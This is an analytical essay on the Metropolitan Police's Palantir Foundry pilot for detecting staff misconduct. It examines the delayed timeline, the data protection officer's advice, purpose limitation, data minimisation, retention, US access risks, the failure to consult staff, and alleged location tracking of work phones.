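The Met began loading staff data on 18 December, when it had 26 days left of its 91-day contract to load the records, build the tool, let people try it and decide whether it worked. On 8 January it extended the pilot to 31 March.

The next day, someone noted in the DPIA that Palantir was "not in a position to actually start a pilot" because more data was still going in. Users would begin testing when the first usable version was available, from 30 January. On 22 January the Met moved that date to 1 April, one day after the pilot was due to end. The schedule stayed that way until 4 March, when the Met extended the pilot to the end of April.

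On 12 March users still had nothing to test, because the Met was adding more data and the dashboards weren't ready. By then staff records had been in Foundry for twelve weeks, the longest the Met had originally expected the entire pilot to take. On 31 March, the last day of the previous extension, the Met extended the contract itself to 30 April. The DPO's report arrived the same day.

The Met could have loaded the few sources it needed for one dashboard, let professional standards staff try it, and added the rest if it proved useful. Instead it kept loading data, and the notes of 9 January and 12 March both give this as a reason why users couldn't start. So the further loading put more personal data at risk and also delayed finding out whether the Met needed that data.

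The Met skipped the usual testing to save time, but the delay also weakens that justification, because users then had no product to test for at least four months. A pre-production test might have fitted into the 45 days between the DPIA and the first large load of staff data. The senior responsible officer couldn't have known on 3 November that there would be time, but the Met did know by 22 January, when the first usable version was still more than two months away.

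Jukes gives a more positive account in his June letter to the deputy mayor. He says the Met extended the pilot because of "the potential we saw during the first three months", and wanted to evaluate its performance, usability and benefits "following initial build". The plan to evaluate after the build fits the log well, if the first three months were mainly for building. The potential he describes is harder to reconcile with the log, because by 8 January staff data had been in Foundry for three weeks and Palantir wasn't ready to start. Perhaps the engineers had shown senior officers some early results, or perhaps the potential was mostly in having joined the records at all, which the Met had earlier failed to do.

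The Met's contract notice, which UK Spending dates to 23 February, still described the purchase as a trial. But according to Jukes, senior officers briefed the deputy mayor on 16 March about the pilot "that we had delivered" and their ambition to use the same approach elsewhere in the force. The note that there was nothing to test had been written four days earlier. The quoted phrase is from June, so the officers may have put it more modestly at the time. On 31 March the Met's executive committee agreed in principle to the investment case for Unified Operational Analytics (UOA), the proposed contract of about £50m. This was the same day as the DPO's report and one day before the pilot's first usable version was due.

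Jukes also writes that the pilot demonstrated the Met's ability "to move at pace while maintaining appropriate controls". His point about pace is fair, since the Met was using the joined records to open investigations about six months after signing the contract. The published parts of the DPIA don't support his claim about controls, at least for the period up to March.

### What the Met may have fixed since

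Some of the gaps have probably closed. Professional standards staff were using the pilot's capabilities in April, and the Met is unlikely to have given them accounts without doing more work on access controls. It had already planned the access logging. The Met also wrote, in the email accompanying Computer Weekly's copy of the DPIA, that the document "continues to be updated".

But that copy arrived on 3 June, and the latest date in it was 31 March. The Met may have made later changes without dating them, or sent an old version. It may also have changed nothing for two months, during which the tool went into use and led to arrests. The Met has kept track of changes to an earlier assessment. Its *Data Protection Impact Assessment for VAWG 100 project* (2023), which concerns violence against women and girls, has a version number (6.0) and a review date on its cover, and a section on who is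 responsible for putting its outcomes into practice. Similar details for the Palantir pilot would show which controls the Met had finished, and when.

City Hall may know more. The Met sent MOPAC a 21-page assurance note covering data security on 24 April and, according to Jukes, a redacted copy of the "current" DPIA on 28 April. On 6 May it answered 49 further questions from MOPAC in a 16-page briefing. The note and the briefing were about the proposed UOA contract, so they may contain little about whether the pilot's logs were switched on. Jukes presumes that MOPAC was reassured about data protection because the deputy mayor didn't raise it in her letter refusing the contract. But she had other grounds for refusing and may not have needed to mention it.

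The gap in retention and disposal shows the least sign of progress. On 31 March the DPO still didn't know what would happen to the data when the trial ended. The Home Office told Parliament in June that it had issued no guidance on the Met's governance, retention or oversight arrangements for the trial. Meanwhile, the Met kept postponing the date when it would have to delete any data by extending the pilot. Colbert and Osborne-Crowley found that it extended the pilot from 30 April to 15 May, and it then got another 12 months, according to Police Professional's *MOPAC grants MPS a 12-month extension to Palantir pilot* (2026). Jaffer reported that the pilot was still running on 2 December, almost a year after the first large load of staff records.

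In its second set of questions, Computer Weekly asked the Met about the status of the unfinished security controls. The force replied that it was "not going to provide this level of detail".

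## The data protection officer's advice: March 2026

On 31 March 2026, more than three months after staff records began to be loaded into Foundry, the Met's data protection officer (DPO) added written advice to the DPIA. The DPO found that the pilot used the records for a new purpose, doubted that it needed so many of them, and asked what Palantir would do with the data when the trial ended. According to Computer Weekly, the DPO advised the Met to adopt a clear policy on handling the data and to train the staff who would use Foundry.

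The Met should have sought this advice while carrying out the DPIA, which it completed on 3 November. The DPO may have advised informally then. The March entry refers to data "to be shared with Palantir" and to the pilot's "envisaged purpose", as though the work had not begun. Perhaps the DPO drafted it months earlier, or had only an old description of the project. Either way, the advice came too late to keep any records out of Foundry over the winter, although the Met could still have removed some.

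### The defence that the Met already holds the data

The Met's main public defence is that the pilot only brings together data it "already lawfully holds". The force used the phrase in its April press release, after the DPO's advice, and quoted Sir Mark Rowley saying much the same. Police Professional reported that Assistant Commissioner Rachel Williams repeated the point in June, when City Hall allowed the pilot to continue.

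This argument has some merit. The Met didn't need to install new cameras or question its officers to run the pilot, and it presumably had a good reason for keeping each record. If a force had a complaint about an officer in one system and evidence supporting it in another, people would reasonably ask why nobody had compared the two.

But data protection law covers every use of data, as well as its collection. A force holds its officers' home addresses so that it can write to them. It couldn't use those addresses to guess each officer's religion from the neighbourhood, even though it holds the addresses lawfully.

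Joining records the Met already holds can also give it new information. Jukes describes a check in which AI analysis of a work phone, combined with data from EBACS (apparently the Met's building access system), showed that inappropriate images involved a colleague and that the phone's user and the colleague were in an inappropriate relationship. This use may well have been justified, but the Met has to justify it separately from holding the records.

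### A change of purpose

Under the purpose limitation principle, a controller must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not then use it in ways incompatible with them. Question 5.06 of the DPIA asked whether the Met was using the data strictly for its original purposes. The Met answered, "No, the data is used for additional purposes not originally specified."

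The DPO agreed, finding that the original purpose of each system on the Met's list was different from the pilot's. The DPO wrote that this was a change of purpose and that the Met would have to tell staff about it.

The Met's answer doesn't amount to admitting a breach, because the law allows a new purpose if it is compatible with the old one. Parliament rewrote the test for this in 2025. It is now in Article 8A of the UK GDPR. The controller must consider at least five things:

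- any link between the old and new purposes
- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the people concerned
- the nature of the processing, including whether it involves special category or criminal offence data
- the possible consequences for those people
- whether there are appropriate safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

A new purpose is likely to be incompatible with the original one if it is very different, if people wouldn't expect it, or if it would have an unjustified impact on them, according to the ICO's *What does data protection law say about the compatible reuse*.

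On this test, the DPO's finding matters much more for some of the Met's records than for others. Centurion exists to record complaints and conduct allegations, so searching it for patterns of misconduct is close to its original purpose. Duty rosters probably pass too, at least for finding people who falsify their shifts, since officers must know that someone might check. Sickness records are much harder to justify using. An officer reports an illness to get sick pay and support, can't really refuse to report it, and wouldn't expect it to be treated as a warning sign of corruption. The unfinished security controls weaken the Met's case for every dataset, because safeguards are one of the five factors.

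The ICO says a controller must make this assessment before it reuses the data, unless one of the automatic exceptions applies. Computer Weekly's extracts from the DPIA don't include such an assessment.

Ministers brought Article 8A into force on 5 February 2026 through *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* (2026), exactly seven weeks after the Met began loading staff data. The regulations include transitional rules for several other changes but not for this one. The Met therefore had to meet the older test in Article 6(4) for those seven weeks, which had much the same five factors but no ready-made list of compatible purposes. The Data Protection Act 2018 contained a separate exemption for crime, but it applied only where following the purpose limitation rule would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime.

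### Could the crime exception cover ordinary misconduct?

The 2025 Act added a list of new purposes that automatically count as compatible. One is processing necessary for "detecting, investigating or preventing crime", or for catching or prosecuting offenders. The government's explanatory notes to the *Data Use and Access Act 2025* say the processing doesn't need authorisation from any other law to qualify.

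This could cover much of the pilot, since the Met says it has found alleged cases of fraud, sexual assault and misconduct in public office, which are all crimes. But the Met would have more difficulty showing that its use of the data was "necessary". The ICO's *Crime compatibility condition* gives the example of a company whose employee denies being on site when an alleged assault took place. The company checks that day's sign-in records, which it keeps for health and safety. It has an allegation, a suspect and a single day to check, while the Met put the records of more than 50,000 people into Foundry, most of whom it had no reason to suspect. The Met doesn't need an allegation before it starts, because the exception covers preventing and detecting crime, but it does need to explain why it couldn't find the offenders with less data.

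The exception doesn't cover misconduct that isn't criminal. In April the Met was assessing 42 senior leaders for serious breaches of its hybrid working policy, and investigating officers it believed were undeclared Freemasons. Both may warrant discipline, but neither is a crime in itself. The Met could argue that small breaches sometimes lead investigators to serious offences, but if that were enough, an employer could use the crime exception to search for almost anything.

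Another part of Article 8A gives the Met a better argument in cases of ordinary misconduct. A new purpose also counts as compatible if it is necessary to safeguard one of several public interests listed in Article 23 and "is authorised by an enactment or rule of law". One of those interests is preventing, investigating and detecting breaches of ethics in regulated professions. Police officers work under statutory standards of behaviour and conduct regulations, so the Met could argue that policing is a regulated profession and that those rules authorise it to investigate.

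It's less clear that rules written for investigating individual officers authorise a standing search of everybody's records. And the police conduct regulations don't apply to the Met's civilian staff.

Another exception, for statistics, could help with the pilot's more general aims, such as comparing absence rates between stations. It doesn't cover alerts about named officers, and the Met would need proper safeguards and couldn't use the data to make decisions about particular people.

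The Met would probably have to rely on the five factors for much of the non-criminal misconduct, and make the case for each kind of record. It could succeed for rosters and complaints.

Under section 71 of the *Data Use and Access Act 2025*, a compatible purpose doesn't by itself make processing lawful. The Met also needs a lawful basis, most likely that the work is necessary for its public tasks, and must meet an extra condition for special category data.

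The Metropolitan Police's policy on such data gives staff sickness absences as an example of processing under the employment law condition, which covers an employer's legal rights and obligations. That condition suits sick pay, but the Met would have to interpret it broadly to cover a search for corruption. The Data Protection Act 2018 has a more suitable condition, which covers protecting the public against dishonesty, malpractice and other seriously improper conduct, even if it isn't criminal. The Met would still have to show that using the health data was necessary and in the substantial public interest. The published extracts don't show which condition it chose.

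### Sharing "additional data"

The data minimisation principle requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. The Met wrote at question 4.12 of the DPIA that it was "sharing additional data with the supplier" because of the nature of Foundry and the broad range of uses it intended. It meant the extra data to support "more holistic views/insights" and more proactive investigations.

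The DPO had seen the spreadsheet listing the systems the Met wanted to connect, and wrote that the "considerable amount of data" raised a conflict with data minimisation. The DPO mentioned adequacy, relevance and necessity in the advice.

Adequacy, which normally means having enough data, matters here because an alert based on too few records can be unfair to an officer, as in the earlier attendance example. One solution is to separate the records that raise a suspicion from those that might explain it, and to look up the explanatory records in their original systems only when there is a question about someone.

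The Met's best argument for the extra data is that nobody knows in advance which records will reveal misconduct. If it had known, for example, that overtime claims predicted corruption and equipment requests didn't, it would have had less need for a pilot. But the law requires data to be necessary for its purpose, and almost any record is necessary for a "holistic" view. If the Met could justify the data with so broad a purpose, this requirement would hardly limit what it could use.

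The Met could also have explored the question with fewer people's records. It said in its April press release that stronger vetting and standards work had led to more than 1,500 people leaving over three years. Analysts could have taken some of those cases, added a comparison group of other officers, replaced the names with codes, and checked which types of record distinguished the two groups. The Met could then have loaded only those types for everyone else. This method would have been biased towards the kinds of misconduct the Met was already good at catching, but it would have given the Met a reason for each dataset before it copied 50,000 people's records.

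### Sickness records and the *Bank Mellat* test

The DPIA also assesses proportionality, using the test from *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)*, a 2013 UK Supreme Court case. The Treasury had barred British financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, over alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. The court quashed the order, partly because the Treasury couldn't justify singling out this bank when other Iranian banks posed a similar risk.

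Courts now use the test when a public body limits someone's rights, including the right to respect for private life. It has four questions:

1. Is the objective important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
2. Is the measure rationally connected to the objective?
3. Could the public body have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the objective?
4. Do the benefits of the measure, so far as it will actually achieve the objective, outweigh the severity of its effects on people's rights?

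In the assessment, the Met accepted that analysing "certain relevant data" might be rationally connected to preventing misconduct. But it warned that "transferring all data we hold" would not be, unless the Met could show "why each category of data is necessary". This conflates two of the questions, since necessity is about less intrusive alternatives. The practical advice is still good, because the Met could have written a short justification for each of the pilot's roughly 90 data sources in a few days. The DPO still had doubts after reading the spreadsheet of systems, which suggests that the spreadsheet didn't contain convincing justifications.

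To justify using sickness records, for example, the Met would need an important enough objective, and it easily has one. Corrupt and violent officers can do serious harm, and the public has no practical way to avoid them.

A rational connection is also fairly easy to show, because it doesn't have to be strong. The correlation that the Met reported between high absence and poor conduct would probably be enough, but a real correlation can still be a poor way to identify individuals. Suppose that 500 of the Met's 50,000 people are involved in serious misconduct, and that 20% of them have high sickness absence, compared with 10% of everyone else. An alert for high absence would flag 100 of the 500, along with 4,950 other people. About 98% of the people flagged would not be involved in serious misconduct, even though those who were involved were twice as likely to be flagged.

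The Met would have the most trouble explaining why it couldn't use less intrusive alternatives. It could use monthly totals without names to find unhappy teams, and it could check a person's sick leave after a low-attendance alert to avoid wrongly accusing them. Some misconduct does involve sickness, such as working a second job while on full sick pay. But to find that, the Met needs only the absence dates of people it knows or suspects have other work, not anyone's diagnosis. If it gave up routine alerts on everyone's sickness, it would mainly lose the chance to find officers whose absence is the only sign that anything is wrong, and nearly all of those officers would just be ill.

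However, staff with cancer, depression or a disability would be more likely to come to the attention of professional standards, and some might avoid reporting an illness for that reason. An officer who hides depression from the force and keeps working could also be a danger to the public.

The Met could probably justify using sickness totals for teams, and individual records to answer a specific question. It would struggle to justify loading everyone's sickness records to generate alerts about named people. It is not known whether the Met did this, though in April it listed "persistent absence" among the warning signs that the pilot helped reveal.

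### What happens to the data afterwards

The original plan was to delete the data on 13 January. On 31 March, the DPO wrote that "it is not currently clear what will happen to the data at the end". The DPO wanted to know whether Palantir would keep a copy or securely delete everything, and how it meant to use anything it kept.

The DPO also raised the possibility that Palantir would train its own models on the Met's data, which the DPO noted would make Palantir an independent controller. Palantir would still be a processor if the Met used Foundry to build a model that spotted false overtime claims, because Palantir would be working for the Met's purposes. But if Palantir used the same records to improve a product it sold to other customers, it would be acting for its own purposes. The Met, too, would then need a lawful basis for handing over the records. Deletion would also be harder, because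 a trained model can retain information about the records after the originals are deleted.

Palantir says publicly that it doesn't do this. In its privacy statement, Palantir (2025) says that it acts "solely" as a processor when its customers use its products to process personal data. Palantir's standard terms (2026) allow it to process customer data only to provide its services. It may use usage statistics to improve the software, but these may not include personal data or customer data. The terms define customer data broadly, including transformed copies, analytical results and models that the customer creates. But Palantir can keep and reuse any suggestions that customers make about its products, so it could use the Met's suggestions to build a better misconduct tool without keeping any officer's records.

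Those terms date from January 2026 and belong to the next version of the government's catalogue, G-Cloud 15, so the Met may have signed something different in October. But the G-Cloud contract also protects the buyer's data. A version of clause 13 in Law Insider's *Common use of Buyer Data Clause in Contracts* forbids the supplier to store or use that data except where necessary to fulfil its obligations. The clause applies for as long as the supplier holds the data, even after the contract ends. In an addendum to another British public contract, Palantir likewise agreed to data protection terms that last until it has returned or destroyed all the customer's personal data.

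In its G-Cloud 14 listing for Foundry, Palantir promises to "purge and destroy customer data" from any equipment it keeps after the contract ends, and includes this in the price. Palantir also says in the listing that deleted data "can't be directly accessed", a weaker assurance than saying that it overwrites the data.

Given these terms, secret training on the Met's records seems unlikely and would probably breach the contract, so it is strange that the DPO was still asking about it nearly six months after the contract began. The contract may have left the matter open, or nobody may have shown it to the DPO. The DPO may also have wanted a specific written assurance rather than a general promise in a catalogue, which would be sensible for data this sensitive.

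The Met hasn't yet had to rely on the promise of deletion, because it has kept extending the pilot. It bought the later 12 months through a different government framework, Back Office Software 2, according to the contract notice on the tender website Mercell, so the G-Cloud terms may no longer apply to the data. Even if Palantir deletes everything, the Met will still have whatever it copied from Foundry into misconduct files. It will need its own rules for how long to keep an alert about someone who turned out to have done nothing wrong.

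### Access from the United States

Palantir is an American company, so US authorities might be able to obtain the Met's data from it. The main law is the CLOUD Act of 2018, which obliges US technology firms to give data to US authorities in certain circumstances. An order can cover data stored abroad if it is in the firm's possession, custody or control.

Palantir's G-Cloud customers can choose to have their data stored and processed in the UK, and the supplier in the listing is its British subsidiary. A US court could still order the parent company to hand over data that the subsidiary holds, if the parent controls that data. Encryption protects less against court orders than against theft, because Foundry has to decrypt records to analyse them. The listing also mentions storage and encryption services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so a second American company might be involved.

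The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, has taken a more relaxed view of its own Palantir contract. It says Palantir will be a processor and the CLOUD Act won't apply, the journalist Phoebe Seers reported. Palantir's role as a processor can't be the whole reason, since a processor may still possess the data. The regulator may have technical arrangements that keep the data out of Palantir's control, but it isn't known whether the Met has similar ones.

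Under its 2026 terms, Palantir may disclose a customer's confidential information if a valid court or government order requires it. It must give the customer reasonable notice where the law allows, and try to limit what it hands over. The Met would then have a chance to object, unless the order came with a ban on Palantir telling the Met about it.

UK law has separate rules for sending personal data abroad, which could apply if, for example, a Palantir engineer in the United States could view the records. As the explanatory notes to the *Data Use and Access Act 2025* set out, the Met would then need to rely on government approval of the destination country, safeguards such as contract clauses, or a specific exception.

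Jukes says that senior Met staff spent a lot of time answering City Hall's questions about data sovereignty, though those questions were about the larger contract that City Hall refused. The Met didn't answer when Computer Weekly asked how it had evaluated the risk for the pilot.

The risk is probably low for most of the data, such as constables' sick notes, because an American agency would have no obvious reason to want it. The risk is higher for records of corruption inquiries and of officers who work on cases involving the United States. The Met could have reduced the risk by keeping those records out of Foundry.

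## Staff were not consulted: November 2025 to May 2026

The Met answered "Considered and not required" to question 2.29 of the DPIA, which was about whether the project team planned to consult the people whose data it would use. Computer Weekly quoted no reason for this decision. The Met may have given one elsewhere in the DPIA, or in the pilot's "EIA", which Jukes mentions in his letter. The EIA is presumably an equality impact assessment, where a force would normally record any discussions with disabled staff. The Met hasn't published either document.

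On 31 March 2026 the DPO recommended "transparent communication" with the workforce. The DPO wanted the Met to send officers and staff a document explaining the pilot's purpose and scope, along with answers to any concerns they might raise. This was advice to inform staff rather than consult them, so Computer Weekly goes a little too far in describing it as "precisely the opposite" of the Met's decision.

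### Consulting, informing and asking for consent

The Met's duties differed for consulting people, informing them and asking for their consent. Consulting people means asking for their views before making a decision, informing them means telling them what will happen to their data, and asking for consent means letting them refuse.

The Met did not need its staff's consent to use their data. A public body normally relies on its public tasks as the legal basis instead. Workers can rarely refuse their employer freely, so their consent is usually invalid under data protection law, and a corrupt officer would have refused.

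Article 35(9) of the UK GDPR requires a controller to seek the views of the people affected, or their representatives, "where appropriate". The controller may take account of commercial interests, the public interest and security. The Met therefore had some discretion, but it couldn't plausibly say that consulting 50,000 people was impractical, because it could have consulted a few staff bodies instead.

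The regulator's guidance narrows that discretion. The ICO's *Employment practices and data protection monitoring workers*, published in October 2023, treats discussing new monitoring with workers and telling them about it as separate questions. The law firm Wiggin explains that employers should seek and document workers' views in advance unless they have a good reason not to, in which case they should record and explain that decision. Another law firm, BCLP, says in its summary, *Watching employers watching their workers*, that this consultation belongs in the DPIA process unless the monitoring is covert.

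The Met recorded its decision at question 2.29 as "Not required". Under the guidance, it should also have recorded its reason. The guidance isn't law, so departing from it wouldn't automatically breach the UK GDPR, but the ICO would probably want to know why the Met did so.

The duty to inform is much stricter than the duty to consult, because it does not depend on whether the controller thinks it appropriate. Under Articles 13 and 14, a controller that wants to use personal data for a new purpose must first tell people about that purpose. Article 13 covers data that people supplied themselves, such as a sick note, and Article 14 covers data from someone else, such as a complaint. So even if the Met was right not to consult anyone, it still had to tell staff about the change of purpose before it began loading their records on 18 December, unless an exemption applied.

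Two exemptions in the Data Protection Act 2018 might excuse the Met from informing staff. One is for preventing and detecting crime. The other is for public functions that protect people against dishonesty, malpractice and other seriously improper conduct, so it could cover misconduct that isn't criminal. Both apply only so far as informing people would be likely to prejudice that work. In a 2003 case on similar wording in an earlier Act, the High Court held that "likely" meant a "very significant and weighty chance" of prejudice.

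The Met would have to meet that test for each piece of information it withheld. It could probably show that publishing the exact attendance figure that triggers an alert would help people avoid one. It would be harder to show that knowing the Met was analysing sick leave would let officers frustrate an investigation, since they can't change their past absences.

The DPO wrote that the change of purpose "will require telling" employees. The Met might also argue that its general privacy notices already told staff that it could use their records to investigate misconduct, but the DPO would have known about those notices when writing this.

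### What *Bărbulescu* adds

Monitoring at work can also breach the right to respect for private life under Article 8. The leading case is *Bărbulescu v Romania*, which the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. Bogdan Bărbulescu was a sales engineer whose employer had asked him to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers. The company recorded his messages for about a week in 2007, including personal ones to his brother and fiancée, and then dismissed him.

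Bărbulescu knew that the company banned personal use of its computers. But the judges found that nobody had told him in advance how extensive the monitoring would be, or that his employer might read what he wrote. By eleven votes to six, they held that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his rights. They set out six factors for such cases:

- whether the employer told the employee about the monitoring, normally clearly and in advance
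- how intrusive it was, including whether it covered the content of messages, how long it lasted and how many people saw the results
- whether the employer had legitimate reasons, which must be weightier if it reads the content
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked
- what the consequences were for the employee, and how the employer used the results
- whether there were adequate safeguards, especially against reading content without warning

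Courts weigh these factors together, so monitoring staff without notice can still be lawful. In *López Ribalda v Spain* (2019), the Grand Chamber accepted ten days of hidden filming at a supermarket's tills. The manager had found large losses and reasonably suspected several employees of theft, and warning them might have defeated the purpose. But the judges said that a slight suspicion of wrongdoing would not justify covert filming.

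The Met has a more important aim than the supermarket did, because a violent or corrupt police officer is far more dangerous than a dishonest cashier. After Panorama, it also had good reason to think its problems went beyond a few individuals. However, the supermarket filmed particular tills for ten days, while the Met analysed its entire workforce's records, including health data, for months. Because the Met is a public authority, its interference with private life also needs a proper basis in law, as in *Bridges*. UK courts must take the European court's decisions into account, and the Met would find it easier to defend a short, secret operation against a suspected group than the analysis of 50,000 people's records without telling them.

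### How staff found out

The commissioner had given staff a hint in October 2025, when he wrote publicly that the Met was testing AI and data insights on its workforce with a company he didn't name. He didn't list the records the test would use or mention sickness.

When the Guardian later asked whether the Met used Palantir's technology, the force declined to confirm that it did, according to HR Grapevine's *'Automated suspicion'*. This may have reflected common police practice as much as a decision about the pilot. According to The Justice Gap's *Met using Palantir AI to root out corrupt officers* (2026), the human rights group Liberty had found that numerous forces refused to confirm or deny links with Palantir, citing risks to law enforcement and national security. Bedfordshire and Leicestershire did confirm that they worked with the company.

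The Met changed its position in February 2026. By 23 February it had confirmed that it was using Palantir's software to look for patterns in sickness, absence and overtime. By then, staff records had been in Foundry for more than nine weeks. The Met's contract notice has the same date, so it could hardly have kept its supplier secret much longer.

Police Professional reported that the software also used changes in officers' finances, their access to files unrelated to their cases, and large numbers of public complaints, even if none had been upheld. It described a "risk score for each officer" and said the system flagged anyone above a set threshold to professional standards. The Met's statement to the magazine didn't mention scores, finances or complaints, so officers couldn't learn from it whether they had risk scores.

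In the week before 27 April, the Met announced the pilot's first results in a press release aimed at Londoners, giving persistent absence, unusual overtime and repeated system misuse as examples of warning signs. This was a fuller explanation than staff had received before, and it came about four months after the Met first loaded a large batch of their records. But the Met didn't tell officers in the release which records it had loaded or how they could challenge a mistake.

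The Met also put a message on its intranet. One officer told Colbert and Osborne-Crowley that colleagues had hoped for reassurance that nobody was spying on them, but found the message "very harshly written" and "quite aggressive". The text isn't public, and other officers may have read it differently. Another long-serving officer said, "we don't know what information they're using". If that was typical in mid-May, the Met had not yet achieved what the DPO recommended in March. It isn't known whether the Met ever produced the suggested answers to staff concerns.

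### What the staff bodies objected to

Police officers can't strike and generally can't join a trade union. Instead, the Police Federation of England and Wales represents officers up to the rank of chief inspector, and the Metropolitan Police Federation is its London branch. Many of the Met's civilian staff belong to the Public and Commercial Services union (PCS).

In February the national Federation called the pilot "automated suspicion". It warned that "opaque or untested tools" might mistake an unsustainable workload for wrongdoing. For example, an officer may work a lot of overtime because her team is short-staffed, then go off sick with exhaustion. Both would count as warning signs under the Met's stated correlation, though the Met's own understaffing would have caused them. If the Met had consulted the Federation before building the tool, it could have heard this objection in time to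 act on it.

Paul Matthews, a member of the national Federation's board, developed the point in a comment piece for Police Professional in May. Matthews thought the case for joining up data was "obvious", because scattered signs of danger can look insignificant on their own. But he feared that officers would stop reporting stress or illness if doing so might count against them. He wanted the Met to tell officers which data it used, why, and how people reviewed the resulting decisions. He also wanted it to keep welfare data separate from misconduct data and give staff associations "meaningful oversight". The Met could have accepted most of this without giving up the pilot, so consultation probably wouldn't have ended in deadlock.

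The London branch, the Metropolitan Police Federation, was angrier. In its *MPF Statement on Use of AI to monitor Police Officers*, issued on 27 April, general secretary Matt Cane called the use of AI "an outrageous and unforgivable invasion of privacy". He said the branch had known for several weeks that the Met intended to upgrade its Lawful Business Monitoring software, but that the Met had never told it the upgrade would include Palantir's AI.

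The press had reported the Palantir pilot two months before this complaint, and the national Federation had already criticised the pilot, so the London branch must have known by then that the Met was using Palantir on workforce records. It apparently didn't know that Palantir's software would also analyse data from the monitoring of work devices. That mattered to its members, because people expect an employer to hold their sickness records but may not expect it to examine what they do on a phone they take home.

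PCS told Colbert and Osborne-Crowley that the Met had informally advised it of plans to start monitoring staff, but had not specified the software or held a formal consultation. The DPIA already covered staff as well as officers, however, and the Met had begun loading workforce records in December. The Met may have been referring to extending device monitoring to civilian staff. If so, it may have told PCS about the next stage in advance without clearly explaining the one already under way.

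The Metropolitan Police Federation said on 27 April that it was taking urgent legal advice and would consider suing under Article 8. There was no public sign of a claim by early December. Jaffer doesn't mention one in his report on the London Assembly hearing on 2 December, at which the head of Palantir's UK business discussed the pilot.

The branch may have decided that it would lose or settled the matter privately, or it may still be considering legal action. Only a victim of an alleged breach can sue under the Human Rights Act, so the branch would probably have to support one or more named officers. Judicial review, the usual way to challenge a public body's decision, normally has to begin within three months. That period had passed for the April announcement by the end of July, and probably for the June extension by the end of September. But an officer usually has a year to bring an ordinary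 human rights claim, and someone facing dismissal could try to raise Article 8 in the misconduct case.

### Does the Met track work phones around the clock?

Cane alleged "continuous 24/7 geo-location tracking" that risked following officers on rest days and at home. He said the Met might use the data to question overtime claims, sickness, performance or conduct without finding out the context. His branch told members to be "extremely cautious" about carrying work devices off duty. Police Professional's *Metropolitan Police Federation warns officers not to take work phones home* (2026) reported the Met's announcement alongside this warning but included no reply from the force about location tracking.

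The Met hasn't publicly confirmed the allegation. Neither its April announcement nor Jukes's letter mentions device location. A BBC report from April, *Met Police criticised over 'intrusive' use of AI*, calls the tracking "alleged" and adds that the Met would not explain how the system worked, except to say that it drew on data from several police systems.

Lawful Business Monitoring is older than the pilot. The name comes from regulations made in 2000, since replaced, that let organisations intercept communications on their own networks for purposes such as detecting misuse. An organisation that relies on the current version must make all reasonable efforts to tell users that it may intercept their communications. Officers should therefore have known that the Met could examine their work phones. But officers who had seen only a general warning that "we may monitor this device" would not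 know that software will combine the results with their sick leave and door records.

A later case shows how much investigators could find. In October 2026 the Met dismissed James Deller, the head of its volunteer officers, after an investigation using Lawful Business Monitoring and Foundry. According to Hits Radio's *Chief of Met volunteer force fired over intimate images after Palantir probe*, a woman had sent intimate images to his personal phone using WhatsApp's "view once" feature, which makes images disappear after they are opened. Deller photographed them with his work phone, sent the photographs to his personal phone and deleted them from his work phone.

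He did this in July and August 2025, before the Met signed the Palantir contract. Either the existing monitoring had kept some record of it, or investigators recovered evidence from the phone months later. The case shows that the Met could find out what someone had done on a work phone even after he deleted the evidence, but it doesn't show whether the Met recorded the phone's location.

The attendance cases don't settle the matter either. The Met accused some senior officers of spending less than 40% of their working time in its buildings, but it could have worked this out from door passes and computer log-ins. The Met did answer yes to "tracking" in the DPIA's screening questions, which might mean satellite positions from phones or only a record of who entered which building.

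"Tracking" might also describe an ordinary security feature. Many employers can locate a lost work phone, and the Met would have good reason to want this for devices that hold police data. Locating one missing phone is very different from storing every phone's position every few minutes and copying it all into Foundry. The published evidence doesn't show which of these the Met does, if either.

The difference matters most when officers are off duty. If an officer keeps her work phone in her bag all weekend, a continuous log could show that she went to a fertility clinic on Saturday and a church on Sunday. The Met would then hold clues about her health and religion that it had no reason to collect. Location data from rostered hours would be enough to catch roster fraud, because an officer who claims to be at work while sitting at home does so during a rostered shift.

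The uncertainty causes problems even if the allegation is wrong. One long-serving officer told Colbert and Osborne-Crowley that the force could discipline people for not logging in enough, so they couldn't just stop using their devices. The officer would probably keep any new laptop in the garage, inside a Faraday bag, which blocks radio signals. An officer who does this may miss an urgent call, and the Met loses some of the benefit of issuing portable devices. The Met could probably have calmed many of these fears by saying whether it collects location data off duty.

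### Could secrecy be justified?

If corrupt officers learn that the Met is analysing their work phones, they can switch to private ones. If Deller had known what investigators could find, he could have kept the images off his work phone, and the Met might never have discovered what he had done. Officers could also agree on a cover story, or stop looking up the people whose details they were selling. The Met could reasonably say that the public's safety matters more than giving corrupt officers notice.

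The ICO's guidance allows covert monitoring only in exceptional circumstances, such as preventing or detecting suspected crime or gross misconduct. An employer must first carry out a DPIA, have grounds for its suspicion, and get authorisation from the most senior level of the organisation. These conditions suit an inquiry into a team accused of selling information much better than a search of everybody's records, which is meant to find out whom to suspect.

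The risk of tipping people off also differs between records. An officer can't erase a 2019 complaint or alter the time she went through a door last month. She might be able to correct a false roster entry, but the Met could have preserved the evidence by copying the roster before making an announcement. An officer who then changed the original might even have drawn attention to herself. The argument for secrecy is much stronger for records of future phone use.

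Even there, a warning would serve the Met's aim of preventing misconduct, because officers who believe the force will notice a false overtime claim are less likely to make one. Some would switch to misconduct that is harder to detect, and the Met would catch fewer of them, but others would stop.

The case for hiding the system's existence was especially weak because the commissioner had announced something very like it in October. The February confirmation gave wrongdoers about two months' notice before the April operation. Some may have destroyed evidence in that time, and nobody can count the cases the Met missed as a result. But publicity didn't make the pilot useless, since the operation still led to arrests and hundreds of misconduct inquiries and warnings.

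The Met does have a good case for keeping its detection rules secret, including its thresholds and combinations of warning signs, as long as someone independent can check that they're fair. If it announced that it investigates anyone whose attendance falls below 40%, a dishonest officer could turn up just often enough to stay above that. Tax authorities, which face the same problem, tell people that they check returns but don't publish every pattern that triggers an inquiry.

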